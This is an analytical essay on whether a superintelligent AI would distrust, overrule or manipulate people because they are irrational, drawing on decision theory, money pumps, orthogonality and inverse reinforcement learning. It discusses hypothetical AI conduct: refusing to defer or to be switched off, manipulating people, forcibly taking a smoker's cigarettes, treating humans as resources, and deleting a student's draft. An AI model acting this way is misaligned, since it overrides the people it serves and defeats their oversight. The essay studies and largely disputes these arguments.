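# Human irrationality and whether a superintelligent AI would distrust, obey or manipulate us

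## The argument from human irrationality

People choose inconsistently, misjudge probabilities and often misreport what they want. A superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds people at nearly all reasoning and planning, would notice this. According to the argument from human irrationality, it would then stop treating human wishes and judgement as a guide, and would overrule people or steer them.

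The question matters in practice because many proposals for keeping powerful AI safe leave people with some authority over it. People can tell it what they want, correct it and, if necessary, switch it off. If every sufficiently good reasoner had to regard that authority as worthless, better reasoning alone would make machines ungovernable. Most of the tools for judging the argument are older than AI. Decision theorists have long studied what makes a choice irrational, and philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century over whether reason can tell anyone what to want.

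### The premises and a plain statement of them

In steps, the argument looks like this:

1. People are irrational, both in what they prefer and in how they judge.
2. A superintelligent system will know this.
3. A rational agent does not rely on irrational preferences or irrational judgement.
4. So a superintelligent system, being rational, will not defer to people.
5. So it will manage or manipulate them.

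For an AI, deference means letting a human's decision replace its own, including a decision to switch it off. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. Few people will dispute premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is more doubtful, because it assumes that preferences and judgement can go wrong in the same way. The last step does not follow as it stands, because a machine that refuses to defer to people might instead ignore them, trade with them or argue with them openly.

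*AGI will know: Humans are not Rational* makes a version of this argument. HumaneAutomation posted it on 20 March 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) The post is short and has a net score of zero. HumaneAutomation argues that people trust what they have seen over what they have read, choose first and find their reasons afterwards, and crave things that harm them. In one of the post's examples, a man values a street because he met his wife there, not because it has 25 lanterns. HumaneAutomation also criticises people for avoiding aeroplanes after a crash, arguing that they should be more willing to fly because crashes almost never come in quick succession. This argument commits the gambler's fallacy, which makes it further evidence for premise 1: if crashes are independent,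 the last one has no bearing on the next.

HumaneAutomation infers from this that a machine would find that people "quite literally can't be reasoned with" and would have to conclude that they are inferior. In the comments, HumaneAutomation adds that if a machine tried to settle the Kashmir conflict and found the parties squabbling over points of honour while the suffering went on, it would downgrade any authority it had granted people and come to think of them much as adults think of small children.

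One commenter accepted the title but rejected what followed. The commenter argued that a perfectly rational agent can serve irrational ends without contradiction, just as a calculator works normally for someone whose irrational scheme requires arithmetic. Unlike a calculator, a superintelligent system might well have an opinion of the scheme, but the comparison still defeats HumaneAutomation's claim that a rational machine *must* turn away from irrational people. The commenter also argued that calling people "inferior" adds nothing once a machine has answered factual questions about them, such as whether they keep bargains (maybe not) and whether they consist of atoms that could be used for something else (yes).

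Another participant objected to the idea that the machine would be exasperated, because frustration is a specific human emotion with an evolutionary history and HumaneAutomation had named nothing in the machine's training that would produce it. HumaneAutomation replied, while admitting this was speculation, that any self-aware agent will compare itself with others and find them superior or inferior "by some chosen metric". But facts about people don't determine the metric, and a machine would rank beings by their skill at statistics only if it already cared about that skill.

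The most useful reply divided HumaneAutomation's examples into two groups. Some show that people are bad at getting what they want. Others, such as the fondness for a particular street, show only that people want complicated things that are hard to define mathematically, which the commenter did not consider irrational. The commenter still thought that a superintelligent system with unrelated goals would see people as using resources it could use itself, and that people would lose the resulting conflict sooner because they are bad at getting what they want.

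### What rationality requires

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, shown in choice or held in mind. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In an example from the LessWrong entry *utility function*, no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. An agent with this utility function might be offered a choice between vanilla for certain and an even chance of chocolate or nothing. The gamble's expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Vanilla has utility 5, so the agent chooses vanilla. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70 per cent, the gamble's expected utility becomes 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and the agent chooses the gamble.

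Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that one ought to maximise expected utility. Preferences are coherent when they obey the theory's axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). The entry also lists four standing challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The standard by which people count as irrational is therefore in some dispute.

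Epistemic rationality requires beliefs to fit the evidence and one another. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs.

Failures of belief and failures of action can occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a case from John Broome in which a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits singing on the windowsill until the flames reach him. His conduct is absurd even though all his beliefs are true. Derek Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) gives the reverse case, in which a guest jumps into the canal because he wrongly believes that the hotel is on fire. Given his belief, the jump may be perfectly rational, although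 he has no actual reason to jump.

Neither kind of rationality settles what anyone should want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as a minimal account of how attitudes should fit together, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate. So premise 3 is reasonable for judgements, since nobody should rely on forecasts that are systematically wrong, but it needs further support for preferences. A careful machine would take into account that a preference can rest on a false belief or conflict with the person's other preferences. Dismissing a preference that has neither fault requires the further claim that ends themselves can be irrational.

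### Whether reason can criticise ends

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. Reason discovers truths and traces causes to effects, but these discoveries don't move people who care about neither the cause nor the effect. Reason cannot oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He allowed that a desire could be called unreasonable if it supposes something that does not exist, or if it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault strictly lies in the judgement and not in the desire. He therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Many scholars now read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, who would not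 have called any action unreasonable. The "Humean" view in debates about AI is milder, holding that reason can assess means but not ends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a related idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, where intelligence means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. For example, a superintelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many paperclips without special intellectual difficulty, so skill at making them does not depend on valuing them for their own sake.

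Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he notes that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. But it is enough to refute part of premise 3. If intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a superintelligent AI could have the goal of serving confused and inconsistent people, or it could be completely indifferent to them. On this view, being rational gives a machine no reason to feel contempt for people or to be loyal to them.

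Immanuel Kant took the opposing side. He thought that reason issues both hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do given an end they have, such as sitting the entrance test if they intend to go to law school. A categorical imperative, such as the imperative to help someone who is drowning nearby, applies whatever their ends. Parfit also thought that reason applies to ends, but he defended a different view. He held that facts about what is worth achieving provide reasons, that desires provide none, and that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having one desire rather than another. Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* sets out and disputes his best-known argument, which concerns future agony. Parfit argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but that a person might have no present desire, even after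 informed reflection, that avoiding it would serve. He concluded that at least one reason does not come from desire. Sobel answers that a state counts as agony only because the sufferer intensely dislikes it, and that such a dislike may itself be a kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one.

Even if Parfit is right, orthogonality could survive, because a machine might excel at finding means to its ends while lacking whatever faculty responds to reasons of Parfit's kind. Bostrom illustrates this with Parfit's own example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives a similar answer to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a machine better than people at all reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning and could reconsider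 its goals. Dung replies that perhaps it could, but one whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no motive to, since changing that goal would mean fewer paperclips.

Dung leaves open whether a system can learn a wide range of real-world skills regardless of its goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. This objection is a reason to be less confident that a superintelligent system's goals will be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that those goals would exclude serving irrational people.

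On a Kantian view, rationality could change what a machine cares about, which might seem to give the argument from irrationality its strongest support. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press' blog, describes how this could happen. Superintelligent systems set out to understand the universe, discover some purpose in it, and conclude that human beings do not matter. Even machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set people aside. This possibility is disturbing and hard to rule out, but it does not depend on human irrationality, because a cosmic purpose with no place for people would exclude them even if they were consistent.

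### Four kinds of distrust

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "distrust", which covers at least four attitudes. A smoker who wants health above everything else but smokes out of habit can illustrate them. A machine might doubt what he says he wants, if he claims not to care about his lungs. It might doubt his choice, and not treat his smoking as proof of what he wants or as a sensible way to get it. It might doubt him as a bargaining partner, and expect him to break a promise to quit. Or it might hold that his desire to be healthy does not count.

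Doubts about the smoker's words and choices are predictions, and findings about human irrationality are directly relevant to them. These doubts can be stronger or weaker depending on the subject. He may be very bad at estimating his risk of cancer but quite reliable about whether his chest hurts.

It is less obvious that irrationality makes people worse partners in a bargain. People sometimes break promises through weakness of will, but a perfectly rational partner with selfish ends would also break a deal as soon as it benefited from doing so. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent might miss good deals because nobody trusts it, and might therefore adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. People cannot verifiably alter themselves in this way. This is a real disadvantage, but it has as much to do with how hard human minds are to inspect and alter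 as with how badly they reason.

The claim that the smoker's preferences don't count is a value judgement, not a prediction about him. No amount of evidence that people misjudge what they want can show that their wants don't matter without a further premise about what does matter.

### Two kinds of machine

Whether that value is present depends on the machine's aims. An assistant agent aims to satisfy human preferences, which it does not fully know. An independent agent has aims that do not refer to what people want. The argument from irrationality needs different extra premises for each kind of agent.

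An assistant agent aims only to satisfy human preferences, so it cannot conclude that they do not count, but it can doubt people's words and choices as evidence of them. This doubt justifies refusing to defer only if the machine's estimate of what a person wants is better than the person's decision in the case at hand, and the decision contains no information that the estimate has missed. An unreliable decision may still contain such information, just as a witness with poor eyesight can still report that the car was red. Researchers have studied this question formally in a model called the off-switch game, in which a machine decides whether to let a person switch it off. The argument that the machine would manipulate people also needs the premise that bypassing someone's reasoning is a way of giving them what they want. Many people want not to be manipulated, so the machine's aim counts against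 manipulating them, unless its designers have defined that aim so loosely that making people easier to please would satisfy it.

Premise 3 adds almost nothing to the argument if the agent is independent. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to obey even perfectly consistent people, though it might consult them as experts if they knew something useful about making paperclips. The argument needs a premise about the agent's goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies one candidate in a related argument, about machines that resist shutdown with catastrophic results. This premise is that the agents place no final value on things like human welfare and preference satisfaction, or that other goals outweigh these. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cautions that general results on agents that seek a better position from which to achieve their goals apply as much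 to an agent that wants to help humanity or save the whales as to one that would do harm. Nobody can therefore use these results to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals.

An AI with goals indifferent to people could easily have a motive to interfere with them. Bostrom observes that human beings are certainly physical resources and might be threats. Both would still be true if humans reasoned flawlessly, and they would probably then be a greater threat. Human irrationality matters only to the AI's choice of method. If people are easy to mislead, misleading them may take less effort than force, trade or honest persuasion.

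Independent agents need not be hostile or even indifferent to people. A machine built to lengthen human lives, whether or not people want it to, is also independent in this sense. It would have a reason to take away a smoker's cigarettes because they shorten lives. The smoker's irrationality might make the interference look kinder, but the machine would also take cigarettes from a perfectly consistent smoker who had weighed the odds correctly and preferred tobacco to old age.

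## Whether breaking the axioms of choice makes human preferences defective

A person's preferences can conflict with each other even when none of them rests on a false belief. Decision theorists use a few axioms to define such conflicts precisely, and experiments since the 1950s have found that ordinary people break these axioms. Whether that is a defect depends on whether reason requires people to obey the axioms, which philosophers still dispute.

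### Four axioms and a theorem

The axioms apply to preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from axioms that modern authors usually state as four:

1. Completeness: faced with any two lotteries X and Y, a person prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
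2. Transitivity: if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z.
3. Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X when both come with the same chance of ending up with some third lottery Z instead.
4. Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

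Continuity is the least familiar axiom. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, someone violates continuity by preferring two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but accepting no risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar. Anyone who has crossed a road to buy sweets has accepted a small risk of death for them, so they probably don't violate continuity in this way.

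Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, so that she prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. To find the utilities, their proof assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For the ice-cream eater who gave no ice cream 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8, vanilla is worth the same as a 62.5 per cent chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing.

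The theorem connects two descriptions of the same preferences. It does not imply that anyone ought to have such preferences, or that people who lack them will come to harm, so those claims need separate arguments.

### How people break the axioms

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. Imagine 100 tickets, one of which will win, and four lotteries with these prizes:

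| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because it makes them millionaires for certain, and lottery 4 to lottery 3, because the odds are nearly equal and the prize is much bigger. No utility function fits both choices. If u(0) = 0, preferring lottery 1 means that u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m), so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m). Preferring lottery 4 means the opposite, that 0.10u(5m) > 0.11u(1m). The lotteries in each pair differ only on the first 11 tickets, and in the same way, so by independence the other 89 tickets should not affect the choice.

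*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko, reviews 81 experiments and concludes that the paradox is fragile. The paradox appeared more often when the payoffs were large and hypothetical.

Preference reversals have held up better. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet,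 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

Someone who chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6 seems to have circular preferences, ranking the safer bet above the riskier one, the riskier one above $5, and $5 above the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic instead explained the pattern by how people set prices. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. On this account, the two questions produce different answers, and some psychologists infer that people construct many preferences as they answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic added that "one need not call this behavior irrational".

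The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they paid participants according to their decisions to rule out carelessness. Those who had chosen the safer bet still priced the riskier one higher about 70 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their own work with casino patrons in Las Vegas for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* and saw similar behaviour, even with bets that lost money on average.

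Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), changes only the wording of a choice. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of respondents chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent took the sure 200. Another group was offered the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78 per cent gambled. The result breaks none of the four axioms directly, but it does break their underlying assumption that people rank outcomes rather than descriptions of outcomes.

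Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), and found the effect again at roughly half its original size. David Mandel objected in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that people may hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two descriptions do not match. He found no framing effect when he added the word "exactly", though other experimenters who did the same still found one.

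### Errors that are worth making

The axioms don't account for the effort of thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), propose judging a mind by whether it makes the best use of limited time and computing power. They consider the best strategy to be the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the value of the time and computing power it uses. That strategy will sometimes produce predictable errors.

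Someone who sets a price by adjusting from a starting point can end up with a biased price even if she stops thinking at the right time. Suppose her first guess is $64 too high, each round of thought halves the remaining error, and each round takes effort she values at $5. The first three rounds are worth the effort because they remove $32, $16 and $8 of error. A fourth would remove only $4, so she should stop with a price that is $8 too high. If she set many prices this way, each would be biased towards its starting point. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right about how people price bets, some of the preference reversals they found could arise this way.

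Under this theory, a researcher who can freely assume how much time and effort thinking takes can make almost any error look optimal. The theory gains support only when someone measures these independently or predicts how a bias will shrink as the stakes rise. It also defends how she reasons more than the price she reached, which is still $8 too high. A machine that could compute the right price effortlessly would be correct not to rely on hers, but it could not infer from her error that she reasons badly or does not know what she wants. A superintelligent system also has finite computing power, so the same defence would cover some of its mistakes.

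### The money pump

The traditional reason for calling incoherent preferences irrational is that they leave a person open to a money pump, a series of trades that she finds acceptable one by one but that together are certain to leave her worse off. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

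Suppose she would pay a dollar to act on each preference. She starts with A and pays a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now holds the cup she began with and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again.

An obvious reply is that she should foresee this. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim acts as if each choice were her last, and Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the simple pump. If the victim knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 poorer. She would rather have C and be $1 poorer, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid a dollar for a cup she likes better than the one she had.

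So he rearranges the offers. The trader first invites her to pay a dollar to keep A and end the trading. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less a dollar, and she prefers A less a dollar. She pays because she looks ahead, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, the trader could extract more than a million dollars, provided small changes in price don't alter her preferences.

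She could still escape by deciding at the outset to refuse every offer, and then doing so. Gustafsson considers several versions of this strategy and rejects them all. If she still prefers C when the last offer comes, refusing it means choosing against her own preference. If making the plan has changed her preferences so that she no longer wants C, they no longer form a circle, and the argument was meant to show that rational preferences don't. She might instead have come to care about keeping to her plans, but he replies that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to stick to it, and that once she can no longer get a cup for free, its loss is a sunk cost.

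That last reply goes beyond logic by limiting what she may care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is departing from a purely formal theory of choice. He has to, because without some limit on how people describe their options, no choices would ever count as inconsistent. One of his examples is a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The traveller would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone climbing, so "home" stands for two different outcomes and his preferences are not circular. Gustafsson's rule is to treat outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them. Applying it requires a view about which differences are worth caring about, and followers of Hume deny that reason can provide one.

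### Real people in the pump

Sarah Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a student, and the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how an incoherent person might react when someone points out the problem. The student had three times chosen a near-certain bet to win 400 points over a bet with an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600, but he had priced the first at 400 points and the second at 550. She sold him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one, and bought that back for 401, which left him 149 points down. He said "I'm losing money" before the cycle was complete.

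He saw the point but could not decide what to change. Cutting the 550 to 399 would only make him "look rational", because he did not think the bet was worth so little. He also would not be happier playing the riskier bet. The interview ended with Lichtenstein saying she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, had participants actually make such trades. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that people whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they gave them had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. They soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and did the same with new pairs of bets. Later experimenters got a similar effect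 just by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples.

Loomes and colleagues doubted that we can learn much about ordinary life from this, because most transparent money pumps there are confidence tricks. People avoid those without needing consistent preferences, through simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep. The researchers tested whether ordinary trading would have the same effect. They had 175 students buy and sell two bets in auctions that ran for six rounds each, with no one exploiting their inconsistencies. Based on selling prices in the first round, 49 students had chosen the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, and 10 had done the opposite. Based on prices in the sixth round, the numbers were 42 and 19. The reversals were more evenly split between the two directions but no less common, and with buying prices they barely changed.

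So people can remove this inconsistency when it causes them a loss they notice, and otherwise they leave it alone. It looks more like a fault they have had little reason to fix than a sign that their ability to choose is broken. Gustafsson would disagree, because he thinks whether someone is rational can't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. But his standard covers what reason forbids in every possible situation, and a machine deciding how far to rely on someone's choices would care more about the situations that person is actually in.

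### Whether the certainty of a million may matter

Gustafsson also has money pumps for people who break the independence axiom. Someone might prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a lottery with a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, which gives her a one-in-three chance of winning overall. A trader offers to guarantee that she keeps this lottery, for a small fee. If she refuses and reaches the toss, he will offer her a sure $1 million in place of it, and she knows she will accept. Refusing the guarantee therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the lottery. So she pays the fee, although she could have kept the lottery for free by refusing both offers.

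The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a person may rationally give extra weight to how badly things could turn out. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus p times the possible improvement, where p is the chance of getting the improvement. Buchak replaces p with r(p), a function representing how much the person cares about risk. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement to the gamble's value, rather than half.

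This is enough to make the Allais choices consistent. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, lottery 1 is worth 1. Lottery 2 has a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of the further step to $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, slightly less than lottery 1. Lottery 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and lottery 4 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so the person prefers lottery 4. The person pursues a stable aim sensibly, but that aim includes the overall shape of the gamble as well as the average of its outcomes.

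Gustafsson's money pump for the Allais choices also works against Buchak's agent. Gustafsson and Buchak disagree about a premise he calls decision-tree separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. If the premise is true, a plan gives the agent no reason to take later steps that have stopped looking attractive on their own. Someone who thinks it reasonable to choose a whole plan for its balance of risks, and then carry it out, therefore has a reason to reject the premise and with it the pump.

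### Options that cannot be ranked

People seem least at fault when they break the completeness axiom. Someone choosing between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra £10 a year in Oslo would make her prefer that job. If she still prefers neither, she has a preferential gap.

Gaps in her preferences can also cost her money. She could swap the Lisbon offer for Oslo, since she does not prefer Lisbon, and then swap Oslo for the Lisbon job at £100 less, since she does not prefer Oslo to that either. She would end up with the job she started with, at lower pay. But her preferences don't compel her to make either swap, and she can avoid the loss by following a simple rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she would refuse Lisbon at reduced pay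 because she had given it up at full pay, and she would stay with Oslo.

The rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. To do so, it would have to forbid some option X because she turned down Lisbon, which she prefers to X, and leave her only Y, which she likes less than X. By transitivity, she would also prefer Lisbon to Y. Both remaining options would then be worse than Lisbon, and since she knew they were coming, she would never have turned Lisbon down.

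Gustafsson has a longer money pump meant to force the loss. She is first offered the chance to keep Lisbon for a small fee. If she refuses, she is offered Lisbon for a larger fee, along with further trades that would end with Oslo. Since she has no preference between Oslo and the more expensive Lisbon, she might end up paying the larger fee, so if she is cautious she will pay the smaller one at once. This works only if she might later pick an option worse than one she has already refused, which the rule forbids. Gustafsson again appeals to separability. Once she can no longer get Lisbon for the smaller fee, he sees nothing irrational in paying the larger one. That may be right, but refusing to pay it doesn't seem irrational either. If following the rule is even rationally permissible, an agent can follow it and avoid the loss.

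This exchange matters because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, for continuity and for the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume completeness. His arguments against circular preferences and the Allais choices do not assume it, so the coffee drinker's preferences can still be faulted even if the job seeker's are rational.

### Must a superintelligent system obey the axioms itself?

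Writers on AI risk have often argued that an advanced machine would have to maximise expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it and a highly capable system would not let that happen. If so, human incoherence would distinguish people from any superintelligent system. Some of these writers have cited "coherence theorems" as proof, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. One can prove that an agent has no circular preferences if it puts a price on every swap and cannot be money-pumped, but requiring a price for every swap again assumes completeness.

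Gustafsson's arguments leave gaps in the inference from breaking the axioms to having defective preferences. For continuity, he offers only a case in which an agent pays a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is not a true money pump. A machine that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might pay that sum on purpose.

An agent can also be competent without being immune to every possible money pump. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies with such boards still survive in competitive markets. Circular preferences lose them money only if someone exploits the circle, and perfectly coherent agents can still be misled by false information or lose to better-informed traders. Computing expected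 utilities exactly is also intractable for any detailed model of the world, so pursuing perfect coherence takes effort away from learning something more useful.

A machine could try to repair its preferences, but it would choose the repair using those same preferences. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices the conflict over oranges and pears, decides to value them equally, and remains just as incoherent. Grace suspects that most such repairs would help, but thinks nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is or how quickly it would work. The most likely result is a system that comes close to maximising expected utility where it is in real danger of being exploited, and less close elsewhere.

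It is also hard to tell superior minds from inferior ones by their coherence, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes can be described freely enough. The coffee drinker, for example, could assign high utility to holding C at five past nine, B at ten past and A at a quarter past. Calling a machine coherent or a person incoherent is therefore meaningful only given assumptions about what each cares about.

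### What a machine could conclude about human preferences

If reason does not require people to follow the axioms, a rational machine has one less reason to call human preferences defective. If someone pays extra for certainty or cannot rank two careers, the machine could have no more reason to disregard these attitudes than to disregard a taste for vanilla. An assistant agent that "corrected" them would be replacing what the person wants with preferences that fit the axioms. The machine would still have reason to discount some choices. Most people who answer the disease problem presumably care about how many live and die, and not about whether the question mentions saving or dying. When the wording alone changes their answer, they fail by their own standard, whether or not reason requires the axioms.

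If Gustafsson is right and the axioms do bind everyone, the machine can conclude that at least one preference in a circular set has to change, but it cannot tell from the axioms which one. Lichtenstein's student could have lowered one price, raised the other or changed his choice, and any of the three would have made him consistent. The inconsistency is also limited to the preferences that form the circle. The coffee drinker may have circular preferences over one, two and three lumps of sugar, but if she prefers all three cups to one with salt in it, the circularity is no reason to doubt that preference.

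## Inferring what an irrational person wants

The smoker in the example is assumed to want health above everything else. An assistant agent would have to infer this by observing a man who buys cigarettes most days and tells his friends that he wants to stop. It could ask him, but it would have to interpret his answer too, because he might be mistaken or just being polite.

### Working backwards from behaviour

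Computer scientists call this inference inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns to act to get a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines goals to pursue. An assistant needs to know people's goals because if it only copied the smoker's behaviour, it would smoke too.

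The method also needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones and make fewer errors when more is at stake. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Choices are random when β = 0, and the best option is chosen almost every time when β is very large. Suppose that β = 1 and that the smoker buys cigarettes on 95 days out of 100. The formula then implies that buying is worth ln(95/5), or about 2.9 units of reward, more to him than not buying, and that the five days he abstained were errors.

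*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a similar smoker to illustrate that a model can predict someone's actions well and still get his values wrong. Noise is a poor description of errors that always go in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Noisy rationality gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated the work or secretly wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no better, because a machine that blamed a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

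### A person as a planner with goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could learn a person's goals and errors together. They model the person as a reward function R, which represents the goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and includes the person's biases. Applying p to R gives the person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They assume the machine already knows all of π, which is the best behavioural evidence possible. It can therefore predict the person perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching, but it still has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

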